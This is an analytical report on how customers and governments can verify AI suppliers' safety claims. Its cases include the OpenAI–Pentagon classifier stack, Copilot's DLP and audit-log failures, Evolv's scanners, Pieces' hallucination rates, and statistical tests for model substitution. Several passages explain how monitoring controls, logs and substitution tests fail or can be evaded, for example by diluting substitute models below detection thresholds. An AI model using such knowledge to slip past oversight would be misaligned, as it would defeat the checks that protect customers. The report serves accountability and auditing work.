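The Pentagon can test the safety stack by sending it requests and counting the refusals, but OpenAI can change a classifier the day after the test. So by its own description, OpenAI has something close to the power that Michael accused Anthropic of having. The procurement-law scholar Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, thinks the government accepted OpenAI's terms because they remove the risk of a supplier disabling the system mid-operation. It's hard to see how they remove the technical risk. Altman told his staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions," and perhaps the Pentagon was satisfied because the terms leave it to interpret the limits.

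The Pentagon could also ask for documents. In October it gave its buyers templates for demanding information about the language models they purchase, meant to enforce rules on political neutrality (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, 2026). The White House memo behind the templates mentions classifiers and filters only as something that vendors reselling another company's model may have to disclose, and it exempts national security systems.

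Congressional staff with security clearances could ask both sides for records, although nothing in the published terms requires either side to provide them. In August OpenAI offered government oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits. It also promised to pilot tools for examining the inputs and outputs behind decisions made with AI. The oversight bodies would control the evidence and findings, and only authorised officials would see them. This could become a real outside check on the Pentagon, but it is less promising as a check on OpenAI, which would supply the tools. Congress could investigate more thoroughly after January, when Democrats take control. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) quotes a former congressional investigator who expects Democrats to look into no-bid contracts and AI policy.

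The public has the least information. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson found that OpenAI had a $3.5 million contract to train staff at US Cyber Command. The contract was active on 2 March, when OpenAI gave its assurance about the NSA. Paul Nakasone, who sits on OpenAI's board, once led Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time. Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency, so the contract doesn't contradict the assurance, but anyone trying to judge what the assurance covered would have wanted to know about it.

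### What a classifier log could show

Even if OpenAI kept a complete and honest log of every request, answer and classifier score, it would still be hard to tell whether an analyst had "intentionally" looked for Americans. Carson, in comments that thezvi reproduces, gives the example of an analyst asking who went to a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York. The log would show the question, the answer, the account, the time and whether the classifier flagged the exchange, but not why the analyst asked. The analyst may have been looking for Americans, or may have been investigating a foreign suspect and come across the Americans' names along the way. Intelligence agencies call the second case incidental collection, and the government has long maintained that it is legal.

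The log entry could be identical in both cases, so it is "cheap" evidence of purpose in Bull and Watson's sense. The analyst's orders, messages and legal advice are more likely to contain harder evidence, but the Pentagon holds them and can classify them.

One logged request that returns Americans' names may be an accident, but ten thousand in a month would be hard to explain that way, and courts often infer intent from a pattern of conduct. The Pentagon could then argue about definitions. Playing an "evil" Pentagon lawyer, Carson argues that analysing purchased data isn't "surveillance" as defined in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the clause cites, and that a one-off question isn't "tracking" because the word implies persistence. He still thinks the new wording is an improvement if both sides act in good faith.

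Tillipman suggests two ways to make the clause depend less on motive. The parties could define domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results, or require a set procedure when such results occur. For example, any answer that identified an American might have to go to a reviewer. A log could record whether the reviewer had seen it, so nobody would need to prove what the analyst intended.

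Because the contract allows "all lawful purposes", the two sides could agree on every fact in the log and still disagree about whether there was a breach. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune that the government can legally buy Americans' data from brokers, and that no law stops it from analysing the data with AI. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, wrote on X that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do this at scale. Senator Ron Wyden, who has investigated the practice, told The Intercept that the Pentagon had been doing it for years. A classifier built on Mulligan's view of the law would have blocked requests that Pentagon lawyers considered routine. The amendment of 2 March leaves less room for this dispute, but the contract still relies heavily on existing law. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal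 with OpenAI, explained* points out that the surveillance laws and rules cited in the contract were already in force when the government was collecting millions of Americans' phone records.

The parties may not be bound by the law as it stood when they signed. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the 2026 standards even if the law or the Pentagon's policies later change. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) argues that "lawful purposes" means lawful at the time of performance, citing 150 years of Supreme Court precedent. A log would show when a request was made, but not which year's law governs it.

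A refusal could be just as contentious. If a classifier blocked a lawful request, OpenAI could cite the log entry to show that the safety stack was working, while the Pentagon could cite it as proof of a breach. Tillipman asks which provision would prevail, but the answer is not in the published extracts.

### The case for layers

OpenAI argues that its protections work in layers. It criticises other AI companies for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work, and says its own red lines are easier to enforce because it also relies on the cloud, its safety stack and its own staff. This is a good argument, because a classifier may stop a request before the model answers, while a court can award damages after a breach. Even Tillipman, a critic of the agreement, says the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection available on paper. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red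 lines are a mirage* also says control of the stack is perhaps OpenAI's strongest argument. thezvi adds that the amended wording gives OpenAI grounds to build its own interpretation of the surveillance ban into the stack. If the classifiers work, they could restrain the Pentagon more than the agreement's text does.

Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose the classifiers miss one forbidden request in ten and OpenAI's staff miss one in two. If the failures are unrelated, one in twenty gets through. But if OpenAI's lawyers wrongly accept some kind of data analysis as lawful, the engineers will set the classifiers to allow it and the staff will have no reason to object, so nearly every request of that kind will get through.

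Commercial pressure could weaken all the layers at once. Tillipman quotes Altman telling employees that he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". Altman expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. In a January strategy memo, Hegseth had already told the Pentagon to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

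The cleared engineers may not be much of a check either. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes a contract document of 27 February under which they help government employees set up and use the system, including at combatant commands. An engineer might well notice misuse, but would have to report the same people they are there to help. The Pentagon also has more than two million service members.

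Tillipman notes that termination, as a remedy, comes after the forbidden use has happened and withdraws the technology entirely. Under ordinary procurement rules, a contractor in a dispute usually has to keep working and seek money later. If OpenAI's agreement is an "Other Transaction", a flexible type of agreement outside those rules, OpenAI has only the remedies it negotiated, and it has not published them. Even with a right to terminate, OpenAI might not be able to leave. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it. OpenAI would also need to be confident of its evidence, because a supplier that terminates without good grounds may itself be in breach.

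### The "minimal refusal rates" document

Doubts arose in September 2026 about whether outsiders knew what the contract contained. The Intercept had obtained more than 400 pages by suing for the Pentagon's AI contracts under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. One document, labelled P00003, was an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon. It required work on "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed that day to an expanded P00003.

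The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first told its reporters that the document was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that answer. A Pentagon official suggested that there might be "wires crossing" between the released files and the real contract, promised a full explanation and then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

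OpenAI's spokesperson said the document appeared to be an early Pentagon draft, and that OpenAI had rejected the phrase and never agreed to such language. The Pentagon's spokesperson said the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI.

They may be right. Agencies do release the wrong file, and the parties could have signed a different text under the same number. Still, The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nobody had marked any of the released documents as a draft. The Pentagon's statement about "active" contracts would also be true if the phrase had been in force on 6 February and the parties had since replaced it, although OpenAI's denial would not. The version dated 27 February has the same heading about mission models, but the Pentagon blacked out the text beneath it. It also blacked out the whole of a section called "System Oversight", which might have shown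 what OpenAI or the Pentagon can inspect. (The Intercept has its own dispute with OpenAI, which it is suing over copyright, but the lawyer's reversal doesn't depend on the outlet's opinion of the company.)

Even the authentic text might not show how permissive the models are. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks "minimal refusal" probably means little or no safeguarding. It could also mean that the model itself seldom refuses while separate classifiers block forbidden requests. This second reading would fit OpenAI's account of its safety stack, but it would fit less well with the company's promise not to supply models with their "guardrails off".

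OpenAI and the Pentagon presumably each have a signed copy, and they agree that the phrase is not in it. Everyone else has to rely on what they say. A judge in a freedom-of-information case could easily resolve this by comparing the released document with the signed one in private. Neither the Pentagon nor OpenAI appears to have released the corrected version by early December 2026.

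## Customers who could not see a failure: Copilot, Evolv and Pieces

The Pentagon and its suppliers knew there was something to dispute. Microsoft's business customers, American schools and Texas hospitals also bought AI products with promises about safety or accuracy, but had no easy way to tell if a promise was false.

### Copilot and the confidential emails

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their emails and files. An organisation can label an email "Confidential" and set a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that forbids Copilot to use anything with that label. Telkom University's *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*, which reproduces a post by a Microsoft 365 specialist, shows how the rule should work. The specialist sent a confidential message about an imaginary "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot about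 the project. Copilot replied that it had found an email but could not disclose its contents.

In early 2026 the rule failed for emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026) reports that Copilot summarised labelled messages in those folders for users who asked. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that inboxes were unaffected, although a sent reply often contains the message it answers. Microsoft acknowledged the fault in a notice to administrators (CW1226324) and blamed an unspecified code error.

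It is unclear how long the fault lasted. Customers first reported it on 21 January, according to Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) gives that date as the fault's first appearance, but it may have started earlier. Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February, and on 18 February it confirmed the bug and said the fix had reached customers worldwide. The rule was therefore broken for at least about two weeks, and for some customers perhaps more than four. Administrators received the notice in February, after other customers had already complained.

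Microsoft replied that nobody had seen information they were not already authorised to see. This is probably true, because Copilot can search only what the signed-in user can open, so the harm was probably small. But the customers had set a rule about what an AI system may process, not about who may read an email. A law firm might let a partner read a client's letter but not want Copilot to summarise it.

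Of the five claims a supplier or customer may need to prove, the first two were true. The control existed, and the customers had configured it themselves. It then either did not run on those two folders or ran and failed to block anything. "Code error" could describe either failure, and only Microsoft had the code. Customers could see the summaries on their screens, but this evidence that something was wrong was easy to miss. The specialist had not noticed that their own organisation was affected.

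Microsoft has announced that users will see a consistent message whenever a DLP rule stops Copilot from using content. The message will show that the rule worked on that occasion. If the rule fails again, users will see no message, just as they see none when a question has nothing to do with confidential material.

### The missing audit entries

An audit log records who opened which file and when, so a company can investigate a leak or show a regulator that it protected personal data. According to Microsoft's documentation, an organisation that has turned on auditing gets logs of its Copilot conversations automatically. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, who works at the security training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes gave a user the contents of a file without the log showing that Copilot had opened it.

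Korman found the omission by accident while testing a Pistachio product that relied on the log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that users could also cause it deliberately, so an employee about to join a competitor could have read files without leaving a trace. It could also happen by chance, so employees had probably left gaps in many companies' logs without knowing it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a slightly narrower fault, in which the log still had an entry for the conversation but the entry did not name the file.

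Korman reported the fault to Microsoft immediately. On 2 August Microsoft replied that a full fix would arrive on 17 August, and on 14 August it said on a call that it had no plans to tell customers. Korman published the story on 19 August. Korman also learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the same problem a year earlier. If it was the same problem, the log had been unreliable for at least a year.

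Microsoft also declined to give the fault a public vulnerability number. It first said that it issues these only when customers need to do something to protect themselves, and this fix would install automatically. Korman replied that this was not Microsoft's policy. Microsoft then said it had rated the fault "important" but not "critical". Korman accepts that the policy allows Microsoft to withhold a number for a fault with that rating, but thinks it should not.

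A fault in a log can still mislead customers after the supplier repairs it, because people go on using the old entries. With many other software faults that the supplier can repair by itself, the danger largely passes after the repair, so saying nothing may be reasonable. Suppose a company searches its log for early 2025 to find out whether a former employee opened a customer list. It finds no entry and concludes that the employee is innocent, although Copilot may have given the employee the whole list. Korman mentions companies that rely on the log to comply with HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health information. Microsoft could not have restored their confidence in the old entries just by repairing the software, but it could have warned them not to treat a missing entry as proof that nobody had opened a file.

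A court could make the same mistake. In Bull and Watson's model, a missing record counts as evidence only if the court knows that the record must always exist, and anyone who had read Microsoft's documentation would have assumed this about the Copilot log. Every entry in the log may have been genuine, but the log was incomplete because it left out relevant events. A log that the supplier could not edit would have had the same gap, because Copilot never recorded the file's name.

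The log was the control that failed. It was switched on but did not properly record some requests, which also made it harder for customers to prove the fifth claim, that their own staff had kept to permitted uses. Microsoft held nearly all the evidence. Office 365 for IT Pros later asked Copilot for the kind of summary that had caused the problem and found that the new log included the files' names. This is useful outside confirmation of the fix, but it is a single test in one organisation.

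Customers received a notice about the emails but not about the log. Different teams at Microsoft may have followed different policies. But customers had seen the email summaries and complained about them, whereas nobody can notice a missing log entry unless they already know it should be there.

Contracts seem to have played no part in exposing either fault. An audit right would have helped expose the fault in the log only if the inspector had known which files Copilot actually opened and compared them with the entries. Microsoft keeps two other records of conversations with Copilot, one in the user's mailbox and one that administrators can retrieve through a programming interface. An inspector could compare these with the log and with each other, but a fault in Microsoft's software might affect all three.

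### Evolv's scanners in schools

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, makes walk-through scanners called Evolv Express. They use low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of hidden objects, and AI software to tell weapons from harmless items. Evolv advertised that people could walk through without emptying their pockets, and that schools could cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices, said more than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners.

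Utica, New York, bought a $3.7 million scanner system for 13 schools in March 2022, according to the BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*. On 31 October a student carried a knife through the scanners at Proctor High School and stabbed another student, Ehni Ler Htoo, several times. (The knife was seven inches long according to the commission and more than nine according to the BBC, perhaps because only one included the handle.) School officials then raised the scanners' sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

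The district replaced the scanners at Proctor with ten metal detectors. It kept them in the other 12 schools because, the superintendent said, it could not afford to remove them. Staff later found three more knives on students in those schools, each time because somebody had reported it. (NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* reports that Utica cancelled its contract, which is hard to square with the BBC's account unless the cancellation came later or covered only one school.)

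In this case the safety control was running, but it did not work well enough. A school can't easily discover that itself, because a student who walks through with an undetected knife looks like every other student. It can count false alarms, because a guard opens the bag and finds something like a laptop. In data from Rockford, Illinois, NBC Chicago found that Evolv had detected five knives and repeatedly raised alarms over harmless items. Nobody could tell from those figures how many knives it had missed.

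The second claim, about configuration, was also in doubt. The commission alleged that detection depended largely on the sensitivity level, which the customer sets. Evolv could therefore answer a complaint about a missed knife by saying that the school had chosen the wrong setting. In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting, but warned that it would still miss some knives, would cause more false alarms and might require extra staff. The company also recommended adding conveyor belts, which would have made the system much like the metal detectors that schools had paid to avoid.

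### A test report called "fully independent"

Good evidence that the scanner missed knives had existed for a year before the stabbing. In October 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Evolv Express at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. The following March it published a 25-page report with an overall score of 2.84 out of 3, which Evolv promoted as validation by a "fully independent third party". A second, private report of 52 pages, which Evolv controlled, showed that the scanner missed large knives in about ten of 24 walk-throughs (42%).

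That sample is small, so by an ordinary statistical calculation, the true detection rate for those knives could have been anywhere from about 40% to 75%. Even 75% would fall far short of Evolv's claim to detect all weapons. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* reports a 53% detection rate for knives of all sizes and says that the scanner never detected some of them.

The public learned this because IPVM, a firm that analyses security equipment, requested documents under public records law and received the long report through a clerical mistake in autumn 2022. NBC Chicago later asked the university for a copy, but the university refused.

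IPVM later examined more than 1,000 pages of documents about the test. Evolv had paid for the test, which two of IPVM's sources estimated cost about $20,000, and had sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons at a listed price of $10,000 each. Evolv also drafted the scoring criteria, which gave more weight to things like working lights and a connectivity icon than to finding weapons. This helps explain how a scanner that missed so many knives scored 2.84. The public report went through at least 14 drafts, and Evolv's changes cut its length by more than half. The published version left out the evaluators' recommendation that Evolv be open about the poor results.

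Both organisations dispute parts of this. NCS4 told IPVM that Evolv used tracked changes only to give feedback, that NCS4 never edited individual ratings, and that the evaluators approved any change to their comments. When Evolv's marketing chief asked NCS4 the day before publication to delete a disappointing score for the scanner's audible alarm, NCS4 refused. Evolv said it kept the details private to avoid giving attackers instructions for defeating the scanners. It offered the full report to customers and prospective customers who signed a confidentiality agreement.

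Evolv's security argument is reasonable for details about which weapons get through, but it doesn't explain why Evolv hid that it had paid for the test. NCS4 also told IPVM that its reports are not "a validation of capabilities", which undercuts Evolv's main use of this report even if NCS4 is right about every edit. Evolv chose the criteria, paid for the test and influenced the text, so the public report was much closer to self-attestation than to third-party attestation.

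### The right to cancel

The commission filed its complaint on 26 November 2024. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, describes two counts of deception, one over Evolv's claims about the scanners' performance and the other over its use of the NCS4 report without disclosing its own part in the test. Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and a court approved the order, which involved no payment, on 5 December. In its announcement, published in SecurityInfoWatch as *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), Evolv said that the commission had not challenged "the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". That is a generous reading, because Ferguson's summary includes an allegation that the scanners failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings.

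The order in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms or testing without competent and reliable evidence. Qualified people must have gathered and evaluated that evidence objectively, but the order does not require them to be independent of Evolv.

Some schools also gained the right to cancel their contracts within 60 days of receiving a notice, and to pay nothing for the period after cancellation. The right covered schools that had signed between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023, except those that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had added scanners more than 45 days after they began using them. Presumably the commission thought the excluded schools had a fair chance to judge the product themselves, although a 30-day pilot would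 reveal false alarms much more readily than missed knives. Utica probably did not qualify, because its board had bought the system in March 2022.

Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, points out that the schools' multi-year subscriptions contained no right of cancellation, so Evolv could have claimed the unpaid fees for the whole term from a school that left early. She supported the complaint but thought the commission had no authority to rewrite the contracts. Ferguson disagreed, noting that the law already lets the victim of a material misrepresentation cancel a contract even if the contract doesn't say so. Under the order, a school only had to fill in an online form to cancel. To rely on the existing rule, it would have had to prove the misrepresentation, and the best evidence was in a report that Evolv controlled.

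Evolv (2025) announced on 31 March that five of the 65 eligible customers had cancelled. Evolv took this as a sign of satisfaction, and some customers clearly were satisfied. One Pennsylvania district increased its scanners by half, and a Utah district quoted in KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* called its scanners an "effective deterrent". But the low number of cancellations is weak evidence of how well the scanners detect weapons. A scanner can deter students from bringing knives even if it misses many of them. Evolv's contracts also generally run for four years, so most eligible schools had only one or two years left to pay for, and those that left would have had to buy something else.

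Investors recovered money from Evolv, but the schools did not. In April 2026 Evolv agreed to pay $15 million to shareholders who alleged that it misled them about its product, testing, contracts and accounting, according to Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026). A court gave preliminary approval that month. Evolv's annual report for 2025 says that it restated its accounts for 2022 and 2023 and had not yet corrected all the weaknesses in its financial controls. The company still had more than 1,200 customers. Htoo also sued, alleging that Evolv deceived the district and the public (Louisville Public Media, 2023).

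### The error rates Pieces advertised

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas-area company, sold hospitals software that reads patients' electronic records and drafts summaries of their condition and treatment. Language models sometimes add false statements, called hallucinations, and one about a drug or a diagnosis could mislead a doctor. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The two limits are equal, so a buyer would have needed to know how "critical" differed from "severe".

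On 18 September 2024 the Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces, whose software at least four major Texas hospitals were using. His office had investigated the company and concluded that its stated hallucination rates were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also said that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement.

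The disputed claim was the fourth, that the product worked as well as the supplier said. This does not count as a proven failure, because "likely inaccurate" does not give the real rate and no court tested the company's denial.

The hospitals would have struggled to check the advertised error rate themselves, even though they had both the patients' records and the AI-written summaries. Suppose the rate meant severe errors per summary, and a hospital checked 1,000 summaries and found none. If a sample of *n* contains no errors, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. The hospital could then rule out rates above 3 in 1,000, which is 300 times the advertised limit. To confirm a rate below 1 in 100,000, it would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. At 100 a day, this would take more than eight years.

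Pieces was in a better position than any one customer because it could combine results from all of them. Even at the advertised limit, its more than 5.4 million summaries could have included about 54 severe errors. But somebody would have had to find those errors and decide which were severe, using a method that Pieces had chosen. A company that missed half of them would have reported half the true rate.

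When Pieces advertises a measure of accuracy, the settlement requires it to disclose what the measure means and how Pieces calculated it. McDermott Will & Emery's *Texas AG’s Landmark AI Settlement* explains that Pieces may instead retain an independent third-party auditor. The settlement imposed no financial penalty. Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG* adds that Pieces agreed to make sure hospital staff know how far they should rely on its products.

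Disclosure helps because a hospital that knows the method can ask who reviewed the summaries and how many they reviewed. But the hospital still relies on the company's own count unless Pieces chooses to use an auditor. The agreement was between Pieces and the state, and there is no sign that any hospital had used its own contract to obtain the calculations. A hospital could have asked for them before signing, along with the right to see the underlying reviews.

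Pieces no longer operates as a separate company. Smarter Technologies, a Dallas company, bought it in September 2025 and used its note-taking technology in a new product called SmarterNotes, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*. Pieces' agreement with Texas lasts five years, but the attorney general could end it after one year if Pieces asked.

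## What customers can learn by testing a hosted model from outside

A customer with doubts can also send test questions to the supplier's system and study the answers, without needing an audit right or the supplier's cooperation. Researchers have mostly used such tests to find out whether a company is running the model it sells. Customers can also learn something about safety controls this way, but not as much.

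### Model substitution

Businesses usually reach a hosted model through an endpoint, an internet address that accepts requests and returns text. They pay for a named model but cannot see which model answers. Large models are expensive to run, so the endpoint's operator can save money by using a smaller model, or a compressed copy of the right one that stores its numbers less precisely. The operator can also do this for only some requests, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. The operator may have an innocent reason, such as diverting requests from an overloaded model, as Cai, Shi and colleagues note in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025).

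Customers have the most reason to worry when the operator did not make the model. Some developers publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a model), and any company can then host them. Resellers offer access to models with secret weights, such as GPT and Claude, and say they pass each request to the developer. In both cases a tester can get trusted answers for comparison, by running the published weights or by paying the developer for direct access.

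### How a statistical comparison works

Asking a model its name is not a reliable way to identify it. Cai and colleagues often got models to give the wrong name by adding a hidden instruction that they were Llama, a model made by Meta. Comparing single answers with those of a known copy doesn't work either, because models choose their words partly at random. Cai and colleagues found that even with the randomness switched off, commercial endpoints never exactly matched the team's own copies of two models over 100 questions, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

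A tester therefore has to compare many answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to do this that later researchers have used as a benchmark. Its simplest form has five steps.

1. Choose about 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue them.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from a trusted copy of the model, and another ten from the endpoint.
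3. Take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same character. Repeat this for every such pair.
4. Average these counts for pairs within the trusted set, for pairs within the endpoint's set, and for pairs with one answer from each. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third.
5. Shuffle all the answers into two random piles and repeat the calculation, many times over. If the real result is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, conclude that the two sources differ.

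Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average. If answers from different sources also match at 12, the result is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0, and there is no sign of a difference. If they match at only 9, the result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. The shuffling shows whether chance alone could easily have produced a 6.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models that they had altered themselves. With ten answers per prompt, it caught a typical alteration, such as compression, about 77% of the time. They then tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies were serving four Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, even after Gao and colleagues allowed for a common, mild form of compression. Each test cost less than a dollar. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and some endpoints were further from the real model than a completely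 different model would have been. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed a change that would affect answers. (Percy Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.)

The 11 failures don't prove substitution, because compression, an incorrectly applied setting or a hidden watermark in the text could also have caused them.

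Cai and colleagues examined how well such tests would work against an operator trying to evade them. They trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its compressed copy, but the classifiers did no better than chance. Standard exams didn't help much either. One large Llama model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge exam, and its compressed copy scored 77.8%. Cai and colleagues also tried Gao and colleagues' method on operators that mixed the two versions. When the compressed copy supplied only a fifth of the answers, the method flagged the operator about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would wrongly flag an honest one.

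### Moonshot's comparison of its hosts

The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models and also sells access to the models. After users complained of odd results from other companies' endpoints, Moonshot began testing those endpoints. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an adaptation of the test, describes the design. The tester replays a fixed set of conversations in which the model may call a tool (ask another program to do something, such as run a search), then compares the endpoint's decisions with those of Moonshot's own service.

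Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives results for Kimi K2 Thinking on 15 November 2025. All the tool calls from Moonshot's service and the hosting company Fireworks were in the correct format, compared with 99% from SiliconFlow, 96% from GMICloud and 87% from Parasail. About one in eight of Parasail's calls was therefore malformed, which could seriously impair an agent that makes dozens of calls in a row.

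Most of this probably had nothing to do with cheaper models. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the odd results to hosts using the wrong settings for how the model picks its words. vLLM, free software that many hosts use to run models, also scored 87%. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* investigates an earlier Kimi model's poor results on this software and advises users to choose copies with an updated chat template, which sets how the software presents a conversation to the model. A host with the right weights could still do badly because of an old template.

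Moonshot competes with the companies it ranks and uses its own service as the standard of correctness. But it has published most of the test, so a host can rerun it and dispute the score, though a host could also learn to recognise the questions. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can fix faults before customers find them.

### Audits of resold access in 2026

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. The researchers bought access to eight models from each of three resellers and tested the 24 endpoints with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that matches answers against a library of known models. Eleven endpoints (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised. The "GPT-5" sold by two of the resellers most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small model with published weights.

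Some of these matches may be false alarms. The two supposed GPT-5 endpoints scored only two to eight percentage points below the real one on competition mathematics, which would be remarkable for such a small model. In a trial with known models, Zhang and colleagues found that LLMmap wrongly flagged endpoints serving the advertised model 3% of the time. But in *KBF* (2026), Fang, Feng and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged five out of 16.

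Zhang and colleagues also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash from all three resellers matched the right fingerprint, yet answered only about 37% of questions from a US medical licensing exam correctly, against 84% for Google's own endpoint. The researchers suspect that the resellers ran the real model but reduced how much it could reason before answering. If so, a test of the model's identity would have reassured a customer such as a hospital even though it was getting dangerously poor answers.

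Fang and colleagues designed their own test to produce fewer false alarms. They ask for obscure numerical facts near the limit of what a model knows, and keep the questions it answers the same way every time, even if the answer is wrong. Other models tend to give different answers. The test detected all 155 substitutions they tried with a model in the same or a lower price band, and flagged none of the 16 honest endpoints. They then tested 28 endpoints on six resale platforms and found seven that were inconsistent with the real model, six of which were labelled as Claude. On the worst endpoint, answers differed from the real model's 48% of the time, compared with 4% when the real model was tested against itself.

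They also simulated dilution, in which an operator sends only some requests to a substitute model. They had a 95% chance of detecting this only when the substitute handled at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the pair of models. An operator that diverted one request in 20 would usually have gone undetected.

The cheapest method, from *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026), is to ask a model repeatedly to pick an item, such as a number or a colour, from a short list. Each model consistently picks some items more often than others, so its choices over 250 requests identify it well. For each of the four models examined most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. But changes in settings easily cause errors. When Miao and colleagues gave one DeepSeek model an extra instruction, such as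 to answer in lower case, the test wrongly indicated that it was not the claimed model at least 99% of the time.

### From models to safety controls

These tests work because many ordinary answers contain some evidence about which model wrote them. Most answers, however, contain no evidence about whether a filter is on. If the hospital asks how often an adult can take paracetamol, a working filter lets the answer through, so the hospital receives the same text whether the filter is on or off. Asking more questions of this kind doesn't help. The hospital can learn about the filter only from requests that should trigger it, such as a request for a child's dose.

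Suppose that the supplier's filter is off for 1% of requests, at random, and that an unblocked answer always reveals this. A single probe has a 0.99 chance of missing the problem, and *n* probes all miss it with probability 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of hitting at least one lapse, the hospital needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

or 299 probes. If the filter is off for 10% of requests, 29 are enough. If it is off for 0.1%, the hospital needs 2,995.

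Sending 299 probes costs very little, but that number rests on optimistic assumptions. One is that the model would answer every probe if the filter didn't run. Many models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, and the hospital can't easily tell whether a refusal came from the model or the filter. If the model itself refuses nine probes in ten, the hospital sees only one filter lapse in ten and again needs 2,995 probes.

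The filter also makes mistakes while it is running. If it misses 1% of these probes, the hospital should expect about three dangerous answers from 299 probes even if the filter is never off. If the filter is also off 1% of the time, the hospital should expect about six. One round of testing is too little to tell these rates apart reliably, so the hospital would struggle to distinguish a control that did not run from one that ran and failed. The distinction is easier to make with probes that the filter blocked every time in earlier trials.

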